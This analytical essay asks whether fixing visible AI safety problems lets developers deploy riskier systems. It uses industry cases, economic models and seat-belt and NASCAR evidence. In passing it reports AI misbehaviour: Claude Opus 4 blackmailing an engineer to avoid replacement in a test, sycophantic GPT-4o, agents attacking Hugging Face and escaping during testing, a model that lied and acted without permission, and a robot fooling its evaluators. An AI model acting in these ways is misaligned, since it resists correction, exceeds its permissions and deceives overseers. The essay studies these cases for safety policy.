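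Anthropic released the model and its safeguards on the same day, so there was no public delay to measure. Its policy at the time would have required it to hold the model back if the safeguards had not been ready, but the launch doesn't show whether it would have complied. If it would have, earlier work on filters allowed the release to happen on schedule, as Dai's argument predicts. Otherwise, that work made the release safer without accelerating it.

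In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic said it wanted better safeguards before making models of this class generally available. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirms that OpenAI's Astra model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release rather than shelving the model.

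Such restrictions do show companies responding to legible problems. A fix then affects how many people can use a model, or for what, but may have little effect on when the developer builds its successor. In risk analysis terms, the restriction reduces exposure and the fix allows it to rise again.

### Going ahead despite known failures

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. It called the decision to release it a mistake and said it would block future launches over problems of this kind.

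Excessive flattery was partly legible before the update came out, because testers had noticed it even though it had not shown up in any standard measurement. OpenAI relied on the measurements and released the update. A company's leaders would hear about many of Dai's illegible problems in the same way, as concerns from a few people alongside good test scores.

Leaders who understand a safety problem can still release a model without solving it if they judge the remaining danger to be small. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it in a fictional company, where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic decided, perhaps reasonably, to release the model anyway, having concluded that the behaviour was rare outside such contrived situations and was not a major new risk. It published the test result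 on the day of the release.

Governments matter too, because Dai's version of the halt assumption includes policymakers who might forbid a deployment. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI removed posts, changed the chatbot's instructions and launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had probably chosen the companies before the messages appeared, so the announcement is weak evidence of how they weighed the incident. But they did not postpone the announcement, even though the failure was highly visible.

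These cases narrow the halt assumption but do not refute it. Flattery, blackmail in contrived scenarios and offensive posts were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Leaders might be stricter about dangers that could, as they were about help with biological weapons and agents that attack other companies. The assumption is more plausible if it covers only the problems leaders consider *intolerable*, rather than every problem they can see.

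### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that is willing to delay a system while it fixes a safety problem may still refuse to stop indefinitely while its competitors continue. In its safety policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others moved ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

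When OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Both positions make a long wait less likely when it would matter most. Suppose every leading developer faces the same unsolved problem and a solution is years away. A single developer can cause the catastrophe by going ahead, and doing so gives the others a reason to follow. If there are three developers and each has an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all three wait is only about 73%. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, though, because each would find it easier to wait while its rivals were waiting than after one had launched. Regulation could raise the chance that they all wait by requiring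 them to stop together.

### How long a wait the argument needs

The delays in these cases differ greatly in length and in kind.

| Case | What the developer held back | How long | What ended the delay, or was meant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger sandboxes and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
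| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days | Repairs, followed by attempts to break out |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Cancelled | A successor, about two months after the planned launch |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with certain weapons | No known delay to the release | Safeguards ready at launch |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General access | No end date given | Better safeguards |

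A company that holds back a system for days or weeks to repair it shows that it will wait, but the delay gives researchers hardly any time to solve another problem. In the two-problem model, an early fix that saves three years of waiting does net harm only if the chance that developers would have waited is above 73%. With the other assumptions unchanged, that threshold rises to about 98% for a fix that saves two months and to over 99% for one that saves eleven days.

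Short delays could still add up. OpenAI's two pauses covered about 25 of the 73 days between the discovery of the Hugging Face attack and the restart on 1 October, although the first affected only part of its training. If every new model brought interruptions on that scale, development would slow considerably, and better containment would then save more time. Safeguards can also slow development without a pause, because they use computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. With a fixed supply of computers, that leaves about a sixth less for the work itself. A monitor that needed less computing power would therefore speed up the work, even though the company was not holding back development until it had one.

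Limiting access to a model delays some of the problems on Dai's list but not others. If AI systems might slowly damage their users' values, keeping a model from the public postpones that damage. But if the danger is that a few organisations become too powerful, letting only those organisations use the model could make it worse. Limited access also does not protect against a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as the agents did in July.

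Dai's conclusion that solving legible problems can do net harm depends on something closer to an open-ended halt, in which the most advanced developers stop until they have a solution, probably for years. The nearest example is the large training run that OpenAI put on hold in August. It is unclear whether the training that resumed on 1 October included that run, but other advanced work continued either way. No leading developer stopped all such work for even a month in these two years. This record gives good reason to expect short waits for repairs, but little support for putting the chance of a three-year wait anywhere near 73%.

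Developers might still stop if they had to choose between waiting for years and going ahead despite a grave danger. Nobody faced that choice in these cases, because every legible problem had a repair, a filter or a newer model within reach. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments is evidence that it would not stop, but making or withdrawing a promise before a crisis is an imperfect guide to what a developer will do during one.

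### What a company would otherwise have done

A company's explanation of a delay is weak evidence about what it would have done without a fix. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the attack on Hugging Face and the possible dangers of Astra. It also told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not only a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show whether either reason alone would have been enough to make OpenAI slow down.

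Companies also have an interest in presenting delays as caution. A developer that has just allowed its agents to attack another firm will want customers and regulators to see its pause that way, though it may have needed to stop anyway to investigate the breach, limit its legal liability or rebuild its systems. A developer that has missed a deadline for ordinary engineering reasons would also prefer to say it was being careful. But a company may delay a model for safety reasons and tell nobody, so the public record can understate how often developers hold back for safety as well as overstate it.

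Even when a developer has clearly held back a model, its motive matters for predicting its next decision. A model that lies about what it has done and acts without permission is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. If OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because customers would have disliked it, the cancellation is no evidence that the company would hold back a model whose faults customers could not see. If the main reason was that a better model was nearly ready, OpenAI might decide differently when skipping a release meant falling behind a rival for a year. Its leaders may have sincerely believed that they were acting for safety, and still have chosen differently if cancelling the model had done the company more harm.

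Some facts are more informative than explanations. A launch date set before the problem came to light, such as the one reported for GPT-6.1 Astra, shows that the company meant to go ahead. The condition for restarting that OpenAI announced during the September pause is also useful, though it would be more useful if outsiders had checked that the company met it. Internal schedules and records of leaders rejecting advice to wait would be more informative still, but companies seldom publish them. Comparing developers that face the same problem but have different safeguards available could show whether those with a fix go ahead sooner, as long as the developers don't also differ in money, talent and caution.

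## How much extra risk a developer takes when safety improves

The halt assumption treats deployment as a yes-or-no decision, which leaves out a developer that never stops work but responds to a fix by building a more capable system or deploying it more widely. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Philip Trammell, a researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, uses a small economic model to work out how large that response could be. He presents it as a way to think about risk compensation in general and takes no firm view on how strong the effect is for AI.

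### One developer choosing how far to go

People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

P = e^(−C/S).

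Survival is certain when capability, C, is zero. C = 0 can represent the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't have to mean having no AI at all. Above zero, survival becomes less likely as C increases, but more safety work makes it more likely at any given C.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and a safe outcome is worth C + k. The constant k is how much better the developer thinks life without risky AI is than catastrophe. Trammell measures capability by how much the developer values it, so each extra unit of C adds one unit of value. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

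e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in C raises the value of success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until these proportions are equal, which happens when C = S − k. If S is less than k, the best choice is C = 0. Otherwise, substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)).

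| Safety work, S | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (C = 0) | 37% (C = 1) | 14% (C = 2) |
| 2 | 61% (C = 1) | 37% (C = 2) | 22% (C = 3) |
| 4 | 47% (C = 3) | 37% (C = 4) | 29% (C = 5) |

If k = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as catastrophe. It then uses every safety gain to add capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, meaning the developer prefers life without AI to catastrophe, as most people presumably do, safety work lowers the chance of survival. Safety work raises it only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than catastrophe.

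The percentages are not forecasts. With k = 1 and S = 4, the developer accepts a 53% chance of catastrophe because success would be worth four times as much to it as life without AI. Few people would take that gamble, and the developer takes it only because the benefits of capability have no limit in the model.

### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result with an analogy. A shopper buys carrots and potatoes, and the government makes carrots cheaper by paying for better carrot farming. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number, depending on how readily carrots can replace potatoes.

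If S doubles, the developer can have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival. When k = 0, the developer's expected value is capability times the probability of survival. Doubling S doubles this value at every probability of survival, so the developer chooses the same probability as before and uses the whole improvement to increase capability. When k is positive, capability and survival are closer substitutes, so the developer accepts a lower probability of survival in exchange for more capability.

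Doubling safety, S, from 2 to 4 halves the proportional drop in the chance of survival from each extra unit of capability, C. The developer therefore adds capability until C + k also doubles, from 2 to 4. With k = 1, C rises from 1 to 3. Survival becomes less likely because capability triples while safety only doubles.

A fix is more likely to reduce risk if it mainly protects less capable systems. Suppose a developer can release either a medium system, worth 2 if all goes well and with an 80% chance of survival, or a powerful one, worth 3 with a 50% chance. It releases the medium system, because the expected value is 1.6 rather than 1.5. If a fix raises the medium system's chance to 90%, the developer still releases that system and survival rises to 90%. But if a fix instead raises the powerful system's chance to 60%, that system's expected value becomes 1.8, so the developer switches to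 it and survival drops from 80% to 60%.

Risk compensation is therefore a reason to work on the systems that developers were going to deploy anyway. Trammell notes that there are also reasons against this. For example, developers may already be putting plenty of effort into systems they are about to release, so outside work on those systems may only replace work they would have done themselves.

### When more capability brings little benefit

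The result is much weaker if capability stops being useful beyond some level. Suppose that level is C = 3, and k = 1. As S rises to 4, the developer adds capability as before, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. Beyond that point the developer has no reason to add more, so further safety work makes survival more likely. The chance of survival returns to 61%, its level at S = 2, when S reaches 6, then rises to 69% at S = 8 and 83% at S = 16.

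Survival therefore follows a U shape, falling at first and then rising. Trammell thinks this pattern is typical and illustrates it with aeroplanes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying common, which led to more crashes. After that, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because passengers gain very little from flying more recklessly.

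The example is a little loose, because the chance of a crash per flight could fall while the total number of crashes kept rising. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the total risk from all deployments is what matters.

The more a developer hopes to gain from AI, the further the chance of survival falls before it recovers. If the limit on C is M, the lowest point is e^(−M/(M + k)). With M = 3 and k = 1, this is the 47% already mentioned. If AI could make life only a tenth better (M = 0.1), with the same k, the chance of survival never falls below 91%. Safety work is therefore most likely to greatly reduce the chance of survival when developers expect AI to bring something close to utopia.

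The size of the response also depends on how much developers are holding back. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which far fewer people use than alcohol, largely because it is so dangerous. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually cause more deaths. Use could rise this much because the danger now deters so many people.

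One commenter on the post doubted that AI developers are holding back in this way, and thought they might go "full steam ahead" until the end. In that case a fix would have only its direct effect. Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024, but expected it to change once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits and large risks. The delays of 2025 and 2026 suggest it has begun to change, though only a little. Limits on access, such as Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, also count as restraint, since C includes how widely a developer deploys its system.

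Even near the limit, a safety fix can tempt a developer to take a bit more risk. Trammell points out that the last few gains in value usually take a large increase in capability, and so bring a large increase in danger. A developer will therefore tend to stop slightly short of them, which leaves it room to go further after a fix. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* draws a more hopeful conclusion from diminishing returns. If each gain in usefulness matters less than the one before, a reasonable developer with a more capable system can give up more usefulness for safety.

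### Other assumptions about danger and timing

The formula for survival is a convenient choice, and other formulas can change the answer. One commenter pointed out that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, and wondered whether danger should rise more gradually from zero. Trammell replied with the formula P = 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the chance of survival is again constant, at 67%. With k = 1, it falls as safety improves, but more slowly, from 89% at S = 1 to 80% at S = 5.

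Trammell also says that his results hold for P = S/(C + S). With this function, doubling S still allows twice the capability at the same probability of survival. But the developer's expected value is S(C + k)/(C + S), which keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k. The developer would then want ever more capability unless something limited it, and the probability of survival would fall towards zero.

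If capability is capped at 3 and k = 1, the developer jumps from no capability to the maximum as soon as S passes 1, and the chance of survival drops from 100% to 25%. Every later safety improvement raises it, to 40% when S = 2 and 57% when S = 4. Under the original formula, with the same cap and k, doubling safety work from S = 2 to S = 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. Whether safety improvements raise or lower risk can therefore depend on how danger grows with capability, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

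In all these examples the developer chooses C after seeing the safety work. If it has already chosen and can't change its choice, extra safety work has only its direct effect. A developer that has settled on C = 1 when S = 2 has a 61% chance of survival, and raising S to 4 afterwards increases this to 78%. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they respond after a delay. The danger is lower during the delay, which is one of Trammell's reasons for thinking that compensation is usually only partial. (The other is that limits on capability often matter.) The delay also makes compensation harder to detect, because a company's unchanged plans a month after a fix is published are little evidence of what it will do in two years.

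Besides increasing C, a developer may respond by doing less safety work of its own, which the model leaves out. Economists call this crowding out. If an outside group builds a safeguard that the developer would have built itself, S may end up no higher than it would have been anyway. The developer can then use the money and staff it would have needed for something else, possibly capability.

### When the developer misjudges a fix

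In Trammell's model, risk compensation happens even though the developer knows exactly how dangerous its system is, although people often attribute it to false confidence. Mistakes about the danger can make it better or worse. In an example where k = 1 and a fix doubles S from 2 to 4, the probability of survival before the fix is 61%.

| What the developer thinks S is after the fix | Capability it chooses | Actual survival |
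|---|---|---|
| 2 (it doesn't notice the fix) | 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 2 | 61% |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 29% |

A fix is more likely to help if the developer underrates it, so Trammell suggests favouring work that reduces risk by more than people think. The extreme version would be to improve safety in secret, but a developer usually has to know about a fix to use it. The worst case is a fix that looks impressive but does nothing. If S stays at 2 but the developer believes it has doubled, the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%.

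A developer that always thinks S is twice its true value chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 37% at S = 1 and 17% at S = 4, compared with 100% and 47% for a developer that judges S correctly. This constant overconfidence makes the world much more dangerous at every level of S, but it does not reverse the effect of safety work. The developer responds more strongly to safety improvements if it overrates each new one by more than the last.

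*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways people can come to think AI is safer than it is. A fix may only appear to work. In one early experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A fix may also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good that Microsoft did not do more to align its Bing chatbot, whose bizarre behaviour alarmed the public in 2023. The chatbot did little harm, and the methods available might have hidden the problem without solving it for later systems.

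Some companies may also do safety work mainly for show, which Guest and colleagues call "safety-washing". A commenter on Trammell's post concluded that when people greatly overrate a fix, it is worth the effort to tell them so. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements about whether a method should still work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release.

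### The dangerous valley

A developer can also take too much risk even when it judges the danger accurately. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. It arises because the developer receives much of the benefit of deploying a system, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

Suppose the developer gains 10 from a successful deployment and loses 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying then benefits the developer on average if the probability of catastrophe is below about 9%. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains 20 from a success and loses 2,000 in a catastrophe, so deployment is worthwhile for society only if the probability is below about 1%. The valley is the range between 1% and 9%, where the developer wants to deploy but society would be better off if it didn't.

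A fix that reduces the danger from 15% to 5% takes the developer into the valley. The developer would not have deployed before the fix but now does, so the risk rises from zero to 5%. If the danger had started at 8%, the developer would already have been deploying, and reducing the danger to 5% would have lowered the risk. A larger fix, from 15% to 0.5%, takes the developer across the valley. It still raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 0.5%, but on these figures the benefits are worth it. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe can therefore oppose a fix that someone who also counts the benefits would support.

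One way to avoid the valley is to bring the developer's threshold closer to society's. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator refuse a deployment at 5%, and agreements to share very large profits. They also recommend stronger protection against theft and limits on access to the largest computing clusters, so that fewer organisations can enter the valley. A regulator can have a valley of its own if it underestimates the harm to people it doesn't answer to, such as those in other countries. The same problem can arise when a developer decides whether to start or continue training.

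Guest and colleagues expect measures like these to work well enough that supporting alignment work remains very beneficial overall. The measures matter most for fixes that make a system acceptable to its developer but still well short of what society would accept.

### Different values or different beliefs

A safety improvement can only help by the developer's own standards. In Trammell's model with k = 1, the developer's expected value rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4, even though the probability of survival falls throughout. Anyone who shared the developer's values and beliefs would welcome the safety work. Only someone who cares more about survival than the developer does, or who thinks the danger is greater, would count the result as a failure.

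A commenter argued that people disagree mostly about how dangerous advanced AI is. Many safety researchers also hope for enormous benefits from it, and even those who care most about the distant future should accept some risk, because AI could help prevent other catastrophes. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell the head of an AI company from an outside safety researcher just by how each would value different combinations of safety and capability.

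Trammell replied that values matter too. If one person cares mainly about amazing outcomes for people alive today and another about the whole long-term future, he would expect to guess which of them works on capabilities a fair bit better than chance. But he agreed that different beliefs could well be the bigger reason. He added that this would not necessarily change how risk compensation works, as long as the two sides disagree by the same proportion at every level of safety and capability.

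That is right about survival, but differences in beliefs and differences in values have different implications for whether safety work does harm. Suppose k = 1 and a safety researcher shares the values of the developer that always thinks S is twice its true value, but judges the danger correctly. By the researcher's estimate, expected value falls from 1 at S = 0.5 to 0.74 at S = 1, as the developer starts to build systems it wrongly thinks are safe enough. Expected value then rises, passing 1 at about S = 2.5. So a difference in beliefs alone can make safety work lower expected value at first, but enough safety work more than reverses the loss, even though the chance of survival keeps falling.

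Better evidence about the danger would make an overconfident developer more careful. It would do much less to restrain a developer that understands the danger and is willing to impose it on others, so licences or liability are better suited to that case. Trammell mentions evaluations of dangerous capabilities as a way to reduce risk without making capability cheaper.

Another commenter thought that much technical safety research already works this way, because it helps people agree on how large the risks are. This would be especially valuable if most developers were holding back, since the most optimistic one could otherwise go ahead alone. If the commenter is right, some safety research is useful in the same situation where ordinary fixes are most likely to backfire.

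### Races between developers

A developer with rivals may give up safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

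Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, that enmity is 0.5, and that the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the second. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.4. That gives it an expected value of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4. The second team could then win only by going below 0.2, which would give it an expected value of less than 0.2, while losing gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.5 would have let it be completely safe.

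In this race, the risk of disaster always falls when safety takes less off a team's score. If two teams have enmity 1 and their capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the average risk is 42%. Halving how much each unit of safety takes off a team's score has the same effect as doubling the range of capabilities, and lowers the risk to 23%. The result differs from Trammell's because the prize is fixed, so a team can use the improvement to raise its chance of winning but not to win a larger prize.

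Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take more risk when they know more. In the same example, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this finding with a later model, in which learning about rivals can raise or lower risk. Developers that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close take fewer safety precautions. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams, it is 60% even if no team knows any team's capability.

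Reducing enmity therefore also lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the companies value those causes as highly as their own profits, giving away half of the winnings halves the effective enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.2, this would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The effect is smaller if the companies value the causes less.

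*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing power makes both easier to produce, so it differs from a safety fix. The closest equivalent would be a fix that frees resources for either use, such as a monitor that needs less computing power.

Whether cheaper computing power raises or lowers safety depends on three quantities: how quickly safety improves with computing power (α), how quickly performance improves with it (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). If identical developers use more computing power and divide it between safety and performance in the same proportions, safety is proportional to the amount of computing power raised to the power α − θβ. Cheaper computing power therefore lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, and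 raises it if θ is smaller.

A system with a 90% chance of being safe has odds of safety of 9 to 1. If α = β = 0.5, quadrupling its developer's computing power raises those odds to nearly 13 to 1 when θ = 0.5, but lowers them to about 6 to 1 when θ = 1.5. Whether freed resources improve safety therefore depends on θ, which measures how much harder it gets to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful.

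Jensen and colleagues also consider helping only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. Smaller subsidies can raise the risk, and helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often raises it. These findings come from solving the model numerically for many settings, so there may be exceptions. The result for large subsidies also assumes a fixed prize, and may not hold if developers want more capable AI for its own sake.

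*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) comes closest to addressing what a safety fix does in a race. In its model, two countries choose whether to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. Making the technology safer can raise the overall risk at first, because the countries switch to more powerful versions. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower when the countries are more hostile, because hostile rivals need less safety improvement before they deploy the most dangerous version, and then they have no more dangerous version to switch to.

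Trammell, however, expects risk compensation to be a bigger concern in races, because a small gain in capability can greatly affect who wins. The two views are compatible. Competition increases the reward for taking more risk, so a fix is more likely to backfire while developers are still holding back, but it can only help if the race is so fierce that they have stopped.

Hostility has a similar effect in Trammell's own model if k stands for how much the developer values staying out and letting a rival win. A developer that thinks a rival's victory is nearly as bad as catastrophe has a k close to 0. With S = 2, lowering k from 1 to 0 cuts the chance of survival from 61% to 37%. Doubling S then leaves it at 37%, whereas with k = 1 doubling S lowers it by 14 points. Safety work is less likely to backfire with a hostile developer, but only because that developer was already taking much more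 risk.

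## What happened when cars, races and floodplains were made safer

Economists have spent about fifty years measuring how drivers respond to safer cars. Further evidence comes from racetracks, floodplains and medicine. In most of these settings, people took somewhat more risk once they had protection, but usually not enough to cancel its benefit.

### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. He called the offsetting effects "virtually complete" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*).

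Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He explained the result as a choice between safety and "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. A safer car lets the driver choose more intensity for the same danger, much as a safety fix in Trammell's model allows more capability for the same risk. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that deaths among people in cars fell, while deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose. The devices protect only people inside the car, so harm to people outside it is the clearest sign of more reckless driving.

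Peltzman's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. The pattern appeared in national trends over time, but not when he compared different places. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman combined death rates and to his indirect measures of driver behaviour. Using the same model, but allowing for how often cars and motorcycles were involved and dropping the measures he considered misleading, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths.

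Later studies mostly found less than a full offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving in trends over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He added that his critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the response.

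### Seat-belt laws

American seat-belt laws provide a better test, because states adopted them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav relied on the changes in belt use that the laws caused.

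A 10% rise in belt use (for example, from 50% to 55% of people) reduced deaths among people in cars by about 1.3%. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists fell by about 0.4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

That finding leaves room for a moderate offset, but a full offset is very unlikely. Given the margin of error, the same rise in belt use could have had any effect on deaths outside cars from a 2.8% fall to a 2% rise. About 35,000 people a year were dying inside cars and only about 5,000 outside them, so even a 2% rise would have meant about 100 more deaths outside cars, against roughly 470 fewer inside. The figure for people in cars already includes any harm they suffered from more reckless driving.

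One unexplained result was that, in one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data extended to 2019, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, and most versions of the analysis showed no clear effect on deaths outside them. However, when the analysis gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars tended to rise in states that moved from weaker to stricter enforcement. The best current reading is that seat-belt laws save lives, and that any increase in deaths outside cars offsets at most a modest fraction of the benefit.

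In a more recent review, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) suspect that the offset is larger. They report that laboratory studies and studies of crash reports estimate that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations find about 10%. They attribute the higher figures to methods that ignore drivers' responses. Crash reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a safety device changes the number of crashes.

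The criticism of crash reports is sound, but riskier driving need not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of study measure different things. If half of people wear belts and a 10% rise in use cuts deaths by 1.3%, belts reduce each wearer's risk by about 23%, assuming everyone is otherwise in equal danger. This is still well below 40%. But cautious people tend to buckle up first, and if the most reckless drivers never do, a law will save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drives differently.

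### Airbags and antilock brakes

Data on individual drivers, unlike state totals, can show who acquires a safety device. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues took this to suggest that drivers were using the extra safety to make faster trips.

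The study was too small to show that for injuries. Its original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that airbags would cut the probability of injury by 20%, and roughly a fifth of the vehicles had one, so airbags that worked as well as estimated would have prevented less than one of these injuries. The result for collisions is also ambiguous. Airbags don't prevent crashes, so we would expect the number of collisions to stay the same if drivers didn't respond to having them. Antilock brakes should prevent some crashes, but drivers may fail to use them properly. Winston and colleagues did not observe how fast anyone drove.

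### Stock cars and Formula One

Racing removes many of these difficulties. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, mostly the same drivers compete on the same tracks in similar cars, officials record the accidents, and safety equipment is mandatory.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR races to measure how drivers respond to safer cars. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they analysed races from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, though total injuries still fell. Five drivers with long careers also tended to drive more recklessly as cars became safer, which makes it less likely that a changing mix of drivers explains the result.

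A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), he found that a 10% improvement increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. If a 10% improvement means 10% fewer injuries per crash, and crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, injuries would fall by 8.2% on Sobel and Nesbit's figure and by 6.6% on Maness's. The added recklessness would cancel between a fifth and a third of the benefit.

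Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) compared races before and after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Econlib quotes their conclusion that the restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. The accidents also put spectators and pit crews, who had no such protection, in more danger. The study's main weakness is that NASCAR made other safety changes at about the same time. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* dates the restraint rule to 2001 and the first energy-absorbing walls to 2002, so their effects are hard to separate. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* counted about 3,000 crashes and no deaths in competition in the five years after the driver Dale Earnhardt died in 2001.

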